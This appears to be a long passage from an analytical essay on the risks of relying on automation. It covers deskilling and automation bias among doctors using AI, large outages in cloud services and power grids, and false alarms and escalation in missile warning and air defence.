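*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors who used AI for a period and then stopped altogether. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies from before, during and after that period, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

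| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out a loss close to the size of the Polish one. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

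Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up and had time to readjust. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in attention seems more likely in Poland than a loss of ability. Such a change would differ from the decline in hand-flying among long-haul pilots, who get little practice at landing. Even a temporary lapse would matter in an outage, when doctors would have no time to readjust.

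A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. According to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors may have improved with time for other reasons, so the study could have missed a small loss of skill. There is even less evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but they studied only six doctors.

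### When the software is wrong

Besides losing skills they need when the software is absent, doctors can accept its errors when they use it, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories that indicate how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

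| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the drop in accuracy is not an exact measure of automation bias.

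*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten readers from the British breast screening programme performed with and without commercial AI software. Half of them had at least 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without help, then read them again with the software at least six weeks later. In the 14 cancer cases that the software missed, the median share of cancers the readers caught fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases when using the software. But they correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the software had flagged than they had without it.

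The same shift of attention can help when the software is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and were more accurate overall.

The software had got nearly half the cases in the British experiment wrong, a far higher share than a reader would meet in ordinary screening. If software misses 20 per cent of cancers and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to catch those, overall detection falls by 6.4 points. To compensate, the software has to raise detection of the other 80 per cent by at least 8 points. Detection rose in the MASAI trial, which measured the combined effect of good and bad suggestions.

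Replacing the second reader could make the software's misses more serious, because a wrongly low score could both remove that reader and make the remaining one more likely to miss the tumour. If two unaided readers each had a 71 per cent chance of spotting a tumour and erred independently, at least one of them would spot it 92 per cent of the time. In a programme like MASAI, a scan with a low score would usually get only one reader, whose chance of spotting the tumour might be 39 per cent if the low score had the same effect as in the British experiment. This comparison overstates the difference, because two readers tend to miss the same faint tumours. MASAI also used different software, and its interval cancers would probably have increased if such cases had been common.

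### How much downtime would cancel the gain?

If AI raises doctors' detection rate while they use it but makes them worse at detection without it, the overall effect depends on how often they work without it. Let G be the gain with AI and L the loss without it, both in percentage points compared with the detection rate before AI arrived. If a share d of colonoscopies takes place without AI, the average change is (1−d)G − dL, which falls to zero when d = G/(G+L).

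Suppose detection rises by 8.1 percentage points in colonoscopies with AI, as in the pooled trials, and falls by 6 points in those without it, as in Poland. Doctors would then have to do more than 57 per cent (8.1/14.1) of their colonoscopies without AI before the average detection rate fell below its old level.

The gain may be smaller if doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already become less attentive. If their detection rate had fallen by the full 6 points, the true gain over the old rate would be only 2.1 points, and the break-even downtime would drop to 26 per cent. Even if unaided doctors found no adenomas at all, a loss of 28.4 points from the Polish starting rate, the system would have to be down about 7 per cent of the time, or 25 days a year, to cancel that gain.

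These calculations assume that patients are similar with and without AI, that the Polish loss is real and applies elsewhere, and that every procedure with a detected adenoma is equally valuable. The last assumption is doubtful because AI mostly helps doctors find very small polyps. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether finding these polyps reduces deaths from bowel cancer. It also reports a 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which adds costs and worry without preventing cancer.

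Adding up procedures this way is reasonable because one missed adenoma does not make another more harmful. Clinics can also postpone routine colonoscopies during a short outage, though hospitals could not postpone all their work when the 2024 CrowdStrike failure disabled many of their computers. In MASAI, software failures affected only about 0.6 per cent of the mammograms meant for AI. If colonoscopy software is similarly reliable, outages alone will not cancel even a small gain.

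Doctors may also work without AI for reasons other than outages. A doctor who spends two of five working days at a second hospital that lacks the software works without it 40 per cent of the time, even if it never fails. That is above the lower break-even point of 26 per cent, so partial adoption could do more harm than outages.

A larger risk is that the software does not improve detection. In the Polish centres, detection was lower with AI than before, so on those figures the software would do harm even if it never went down. In radiology, American hospitals widely adopted an earlier kind of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit, as Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

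### Protecting doctors' judgement

Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends that doctors reach their own conclusion before they see the software's, and calls this the cheapest protection. The MASAI trial used a partial version, in which radiologists saw the software's risk score from the start but were told to reveal its marks on the images only after reading them. The trial did not compare this with showing the marks immediately, so its results don't show how much the delay helped.

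A stricter method is to hide the software's result from the radiologists until they have finished reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of this method, called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading. The method protects the radiologists' independence, but two people still read every mammogram, so it gives up MASAI's main saving in work.

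Trying to change radiologists' attitudes towards AI has been less successful. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, primed groups of radiologists with different attitudes before they read mammograms and found no significant difference in their errors. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch has suggested showing users how confident the software is and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested neither idea.

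If Bainbridge is right, regular practice without AI should help doctors keep their skills, but the evidence conflicts. Doctors in both the Japanese and Polish studies alternated between working with and without the software, yet their detection without it declined only in Poland. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to different amounts of unaided practice and then switching the software off without warning.

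Hospitals could also give AI only to the doctors who benefit most. Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising trainees and doctors early in their careers, since the software raised detection only among the less experienced. But in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same pattern in brain scans. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. A hospital that gives AI to its juniors still needs experienced doctors to check their work.

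Makers of the software could instead lower the threshold for marking an area, so that it misses fewer cancers. This is attractive because false alarms did not make readers in the British experiment less accurate, though even with AI they cleared only 39 per cent of the healthy women whom the software had flagged. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median time per case rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, so a programme with a lower threshold would lose some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

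## Cloud services and power grids

A hospital cannot go a day without electricity or the computers that hold its patients' records. Software makes many of the operating decisions behind both. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, use programs to choose which machines handle each request. On a power grid, automatic switches called relays disconnect faulty equipment in about a tenth of a second. Both systems work too quickly for people to run them by hand, so a fault can spread a long way before anyone understands it.

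### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. It runs in the core of Windows, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the program itself. But several times a day, CrowdStrike also sent out small files that described new kinds of attack, and these went to all customers at once.

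According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, a file it released on 19 July 2024 contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed for months, but earlier files allowed any value in the 21st place, so the program had never needed to read it. A separate checking program should have rejected the new file, but it was also written as if there would be 21 inputs.

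CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many could not receive the correction because they crashed every time they started. Technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had crashed.

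Delta Air Lines' chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or 20 hours for 500 technicians working without a break. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the changes.

Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, scanned computer services visible from the internet to look for the effect on American hospitals. In a 2025 paper, they reported that 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent, lost at least one service. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, such as health records and fetal monitoring. Most services returned within six hours.

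CrowdStrike rejected the study because the researchers had not checked whether the hospitals used its software, and because part of Microsoft's cloud had failed at about the same time. Given the timing, CrowdStrike is still the most likely cause of most of the failures. But the study measured only interruptions, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

### Amazon's empty address record

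Amazon traced the failure of its cloud on 19 and 20 October 2025 to a timing fault in its own automation. Computers use the domain name system to look up one another's numerical addresses by name. Many of Amazon's services in northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB. One program writes plans that list the database's current addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them. The copies run in separate places so that if one fails, the others can continue.

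That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it acted, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the other copy had begun its routine cleanup of plans that were many versions out of date, and it deleted the plan now in use. This left the main record with no addresses and in an inconsistent state that prevented every copy from correcting it.

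Each step was reasonable by itself, and the copies that interfered with each other existed to make the system more reliable. Sagan had described the same danger in the nuclear arsenal's backup systems.

Engineers restored the record in less than three hours, but the region needed almost 12 more to recover. Another Amazon system must keep renewing a short lease on each physical server the company rents out, and the leases had lapsed while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system had so many leases to renew that requests expired before it could process them and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines until the queue cleared. Automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service because its network settings had not arrived yet, which reduced capacity.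 Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9.36 a.m.

Fourteen hours is about 0.16 per cent of a year, and a company that runs its own servers may well have more downtime than that. But the companies that shared Amazon's region lost service on the same morning. Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds Bank were among those affected. Someone whose messaging app fails can usually switch to another, but this helps less if the other app depends on the same database.

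### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the automatic disconnection of equipment did far more damage in less than half a minute. Spain and Portugal lost power at 12.33 p.m. in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel.

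The problem was high voltage, which can destroy equipment, so relays disconnect a generator when the voltage rises above a set threshold. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage. Generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage began to swing across the grid. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how a cable to France operated. These measures also raised the voltage, and then the disconnections began.

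| Time | What disconnected |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada, with 355 megawatts of wind and solar power behind it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar power in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar power in several provinces |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The remaining cable link to France, as the whole system collapsed |

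A simplified example shows why the disconnections did not stop. Suppose ten solar parks are set to disconnect at 435, 436, 437 kilovolts and so on, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 435, the first park disconnects and the voltage rises to 436.5, which disconnects the second park, and this continues until all ten are disconnected. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.5 kilovolts, the second park would stay connected and the cascade would stop.

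Spain's rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420, so normal operation in Spain could come close to the voltage at which plants disconnect. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when they cut their output. Some conventional power stations that should have helped control the voltage absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty.

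Many relays had unsuitable settings too. The Granada transformer disconnected while the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well within the limit, because its relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Digital Substation, an engineering publication, counts at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable rules. Each relay protected its owner's equipment, but together the disconnections cut off the supply that all the owners depended on.

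Spain and Portugal also had automatic schemes that cut off some customers in an emergency. Engineers had designed these mainly for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand restores the balance. The schemes worked as programmed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

The grid was complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, but the blackout was hardly inevitable, because better rules and inspections could have corrected many of its causes. The panel concluded that the solutions were already technically feasible.

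### Why grids cannot do without automatic protection

In the Iberian blackout, the part of the system that people controlled was too slow, which weakens the case for giving control back to them. Spanish operators connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and at 12.32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use. The rest would have helped, but ENTSO-E found that there was no time to switch it on. Among its recommendations are generators that respond to voltage automatically and emergency schemes that can handle fast voltage changes, both of which involve more automation and better coordination.

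Relays also prevent equipment damage that takes much longer to fix than a blackout. Replacing a large transformer can take a year or more. Portugal had its power back in 12 hours and Spain in 16, largely because the equipment had survived.

Devices that disconnect power lines to protect them caused cascading failures before computers ran the grid. In November 1965, a single relay in Ontario that was set too low disconnected a power line. The line's load moved to neighbouring lines, which then disconnected too, and about 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost power.

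People do not always use the time they have. In August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour between the loss of the first important line and the point at which a cascade became unavoidable. The official investigation found that cutting off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the cascade. But a software fault had silenced the operators' alarms, so they did not know how serious the situation was, and about 50 million people lost power. Bainbridge had warned twenty years earlier that somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken.

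### Six days of outages in November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, so many American organisations had system failures that people suspected a common cause. On the first day, Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the cause was a bug Microsoft had introduced in July, and that safeguards meant to keep a fault within one region did not work. On 13 November, Workday, whose software handles payroll and staffing, had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies. Its disaster-recovery system had an unintended connection to its live databases. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had outages between 16 and 17 November.

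The most disruptive failure was at the FAA, which runs US air traffic control. On the afternoon of 13 November, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. Departures stopped nationwide at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic did not resume until 8.15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). It was the longest nationwide stoppage since September 2001.

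A single new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, set off the ground stop. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. He said technicians had failed to install the router on 21 October because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite the same problem, and the router flooded the network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The failure affected both the primary and backup lines used by controllers, so the backup gave much less protection than it appeared to.

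The two explanations are compatible. A person continued when he should have stopped, and the network let one device in Arkansas disrupt centres across the country. So one investigator could classify the event as human error and another as software failure.

The same difficulty affects the best-known statistics on outages. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, has estimated that human error plays some part in between two-thirds and four-fifths of outages. Defenders of automation can fairly cite this estimate. In 2017, for instance, an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and took far too many servers offline, disrupting much of the web for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and prevented it from going below a safe minimum. But the institute's estimate includes outages in which staff mismanaged automated equipment, so removing the staff would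 not prevent all of those failures. It would also remove the people who fix faults before they cause outages, and no statistic counts the outages they prevent.

The government and the companies found no evidence that the week's many outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

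### Hurried patching

AI may have contributed indirectly to recent outages. AI tools find security flaws in software quickly and cheaply, and organisations then hurry to install the updates, called patches, that fix them. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. Because one update can fix hundreds of flaws, companies did not have to install 20 times as many updates, but each update changed more code. Companies also installed some emergency patches in essential systems within hours, without full testing.

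The clearest example is the NSA. AI had recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after organisations patched the flaws, some systems did not come back up as expected, including at the NSA. Bank executives reportedly told lawmakers something similar about their own outages (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

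The other failures fit this explanation less well. The FAA was replacing copper wires with fibre. Microsoft's bug dated from July, and the company has not explained what the original change was for. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) nevertheless calls the outages the first true wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI, which is more than the evidence supports.

Delaying security patches can also disrupt hospitals. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England, or 34 per cent, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier, but the affected organisations had not protected their machines. Tully and colleagues detected interruptions in 34 per cent of American hospitals during the CrowdStrike failure. The two figures measure different things, but they make it hard to argue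 that hospitals would be safer if they updated less.

In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that as a technology chief he used to let patches "bake in" before installing them, so that other organisations would find any faults first. He thinks companies can no longer wait, and attackers did exploit the PHP flaws within days.

Whether a company should wait to patch depends on the flaw. If patching immediately carries a 1 per cent chance of an outage, waiting a week cuts this to 0.2 per cent, and a successful attack would cost ten times as much as an outage, then waiting makes sense only if the chance of such an attack through that flaw during the week is below 0.08 per cent. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, and many of those attacks probably reached only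 a small share of companies. On these assumptions, waiting a week would be safer for most flaws but a bad mistake for a few, such as those in PHP. Patching every flaw immediately would therefore cause more outages than necessary.

The risks become harder to weigh as AI improves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, believes that AI helps defenders more than attackers because companies can now find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, says that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at repairing them. Google has seen attackers use AI to study a patch and work out the flaw it repairs, so publishing a patch can also help them attack systems that have not installed it. Neuberger's view seems right for organisations that can test and install patches quickly. A hospital with old computers and a small technical staff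 may end up worse off as more existing flaws are found.

### When AI and infrastructure need each other

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI and infrastructure now depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing electricity, transport and communications, and it needs power, water, data centres and telecommunications to work. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course.

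They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The three want governments and companies to apply established methods for managing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure while the systems are still being built. They believe companies are now investing so much that the projects can bear the cost of greater resilience, and that later changes might be prohibitively expensive.

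The argument about timing is persuasive, and staffing makes it stronger. A utility that installs AI today still employs people who have run the network without it, and they can write the manual procedures and teach them. In twenty years the utility may have to reconstruct that knowledge from documents.

Mutual dependence is most dangerous during a restart. If a grid operator needs an AI service to restore power, and the data centre behind that service needs power from the grid, neither can start first. Backup generators solve this only while their fuel lasts. Power and telephone networks already have a similar problem. During the Iberian blackout, mobile service faded as the batteries at phone masts ran down. At least one system must be able to start without the other, and the grid is the obvious choice because almost everything else needs it.

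There is less evidence that AI has already made infrastructure more fragile. The CrowdStrike crash came from a miscounted list, Amazon's outage came from two programs acting in the wrong order, and Spain's relays compared a voltage with a fixed number. No AI model made any of these decisions. The cases show how badly automation can fail when many organisations share it, and Pendleton and colleagues forecast that AI will extend this problem to more of the important decisions.

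### Releasing updates in stages

The simplest protection against a faulty update is to send it to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the computers that crashed and waited for the results, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. It has since begun to release these updates in stages, and customers can choose how soon they receive them. A delay of an hour or two gives attackers a little more time, but that risk is small compared with the harm from a failure of this size.

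The first group of machines to receive an update has to be large enough to reveal a fault. A fault that crashes nearly every machine will show up in a handful, but one that crashes one machine in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 machines for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The first group should also resemble the rest, because a company that tests updates only on its own new laptops may learn little about how they will run on a hospital's old servers.

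Staging would have helped much less with the other failures. Microsoft's bug lay dormant for about four months, longer than any normal trial period. Amazon's fault occurred only when an unusual delay coincided with a cleanup. The FAA's contractor was already installing routers one site at a time, and says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned. Staging limits how many machines receive a change, but not how far a failure can spread from one of them. To limit the spread, engineers have to divide the network so that a flood of messages or a bad record stays in one part, and Microsoft's outage shows that they need to test those divisions too.

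Published evidence on the benefit of staging comes mostly from companies describing their own systems. Google's engineers wrote in 2016 that changes to live systems caused roughly 70 per cent of the company's outages, and they recommended gradual releases and quick reversal. The figure indicates the share of outages that staging could help prevent, but does not measure how many it actually prevents. A company could measure this by randomly varying the size and length of the first stage across its routine updates and counting the faults that got past it.

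### Restarting by hand

After a total blackout, operators need a few power stations that can perform a black start, which means starting without electricity from the grid. They then reconnect other stations and customers in small steps while keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. If those grids had failed too, the recovery would probably have taken much longer.

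Digital Substation reports that the Iberian investigation recommended compulsory black-start tests every three years or after major changes to protection or voltage-control equipment. American rules already require a test of each black-start station at least every three years. Such a test shows that one station can start, which is essential, but not that dozens of companies can rebuild a national grid together while the telephones are failing.

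Computer networks need a careful restart for the same reason, as Amazon found when its servers all requested new leases at once. In October 2021 a command issued during routine maintenance cut off Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. The company had regularly rehearsed losing a whole data centre or region, and its engineers said they had learned from these drills how to restore services gradually, without a surge in traffic or electricity use. But they had never rehearsed losing the entire network, and the failure disabled many of the tools they normally used to investigate outages.

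This account is modest evidence because it comes from one company, and people who have invested in drills have a reason to praise them. It still supports the claim that practice with smaller failures helps people handle the later stages of a larger one, but it gives less support to the idea that practice helps them find an unfamiliar fault.

Drills can cause failures too. Goldstein attributes one of the November 2026 outages, apparently Workday's, to a disaster-recovery test. Companies can reduce this risk by testing a small part of the system first, at a quiet time, as they should with updates. A hospital could begin by running one ward on paper for a morning and recording how long each prescription and test result takes, before an outage forces every ward onto paper at once.

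## Missile warning and military crises

Engineers can usually restart a failed power grid within a day, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile. One mistaken launch could kill millions of people, so a warning system that works almost perfectly for decades might still be too dangerous to rely on.

Early-warning systems combine satellite and radar data and indicate to officers whether an attack seems to be under way. Air-defence systems classify approaching objects, and some of them fire without human approval when in automatic mode. Newer military AI tools suggest targets and summarise intelligence.

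### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriots

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

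Petrov used knowledge that the system lacked, like Meehl's clinician who knows about the broken leg. But he may not have prevented a war single-handedly, since he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted an attack by five missiles. He later said he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. He also thought colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

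People remember Petrov because he was right. His success is weak evidence about human judgement in general, because a program that dismissed every alarm would also have been right every time so far. Three weeks earlier, Soviet commanders had misjudged a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, and a fighter pilot shot it down on their orders, killing 269 people.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a similar mistake on 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. An Iranian airliner took off from an airport that fighters also used. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification code, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing and sending a civilian code. The captain had the airliner shot down, killing all 290 people on board.

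*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. The paper states that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. The Navy's investigation supports the weaker claim that the system held the right data and the crew misread it under stress. Poor design also contributed, because the large displays did not show the aircraft's altitude. The captain of a nearby American frigate judged the same aircraft harmless. Software that held fire whenever it detected a civilian code would have spared the airliner, but an attacker could exploit that rule by sending a false code.

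In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system trusted software that misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the electronic identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. On 2 April another computer classified a US Navy fighter as a ballistic missile. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, soldiers made their launchers ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched, killing the pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to simultaneous human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to the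 automated settings.

Patriots also intercepted about nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that campaign, which people could not have done fast enough by hand. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even an error rate of one in a million would produce several misidentifications.

Petrov was right to distrust his system, while the Vincennes crew needed to pay closer attention to theirs. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would have prevented one kind of accident and made the other more likely.

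### How believable is an alarm?

Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and an officer should suspect a fault. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 each day, the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false.

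A better system might give false alarms a tenth as often. In the crisis, about ten of every eleven alarms would then be real, so officers would have good reason to believe the false one too. The improvement still reduces the risk of a mistaken retaliation unless officers become at least ten times as likely to act on a false alarm. If they acted on 2 per cent of the old system's false alarms, they would have to act on 20 per cent of the new one's to cancel the gain.

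Officers can also check one source against another. In November 1979, a training scenario was mistakenly loaded into an American warning computer, which then showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, which had detected no missiles. Petrov similarly looked for confirmation from radar. If one AI model merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, it might be more accurate on average, but an officer who saw only that assessment could not make this check.

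### How automation could start a war or widen one

In an article on autonomous weapons, NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental if the action itself was a mistake, such as a launch caused by a fault. It is inadvertent if a state means to act but does not expect its opponent to treat the action as an escalation. Software could cause either kind, and two opposing systems could turn a small incident into a large one by reacting to each other.

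If each side's software answers an attack with one that is 20 per cent larger, the attacks grow to more than ten times their original size after 13 replies. Leaders have 13 hours to notice and change the rule if each reply takes an hour, but only 13 seconds if each takes a second. If each reply were smaller than the attack before it, the fighting would die down, and faster replies would end it sooner. So speed is dangerous mainly when the rules for replying are bad, because it leaves too little time to correct them.

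CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of such "flash wars", by analogy with the stock market flash crash. A war would be harder to stop than a crash, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no institution can pause two armed forces at once.

The best-known experiment on this risk is a RAND wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). It was set in a future Asian crisis in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players changed how much freedom they gave these systems to signal their resolve, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The game shows how such a crisis might unfold, but not how likely one is or whether the same players would have escalated without autonomous weapons.

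False confidence could be dangerous even if people made every decision to fire. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around the command system, including in conventional sensors and intelligence systems, could make leaders too sure of the information they receive. A president might unknowingly rely on an AI model's judgement because an analyst used the model several steps earlier.

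### How automation could prevent one

Automation could also reduce the danger. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have ten minutes or less to decide on a response. If software cut three minutes from the time needed to assess an alarm, the president could have 13 minutes instead of ten. That benefit depends on commanders giving the extra minutes to the president and not using them to launch sooner.

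Software also does not panic, as a crew under fire may. On the Vincennes, a program that simply repeated in plain words that the airliner was climbing might have saved it.

The Soviet system Perimeter was designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most accounts say a small crew in a bunker would still have had to order the launch. Some of the people who worked on Perimeter argued that it made leaders less likely to launch on a doubtful warning, since they could wait for proof without losing the ability to strike back. Their reasoning is logical, but a system that can retaliate without the leadership also creates a new way to launch by mistake.

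The researcher Leo Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI can help leaders by mapping many possible routes through a crisis instead of predicting one. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also wants governments to use AI to study escalation, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Neither offers evidence that AI has calmed a real crisis. Such evidence would be hard to find because researchers cannot count wars that did not happen.

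### Do people follow the machine?

Whether better warnings help depends partly on how people treat them. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

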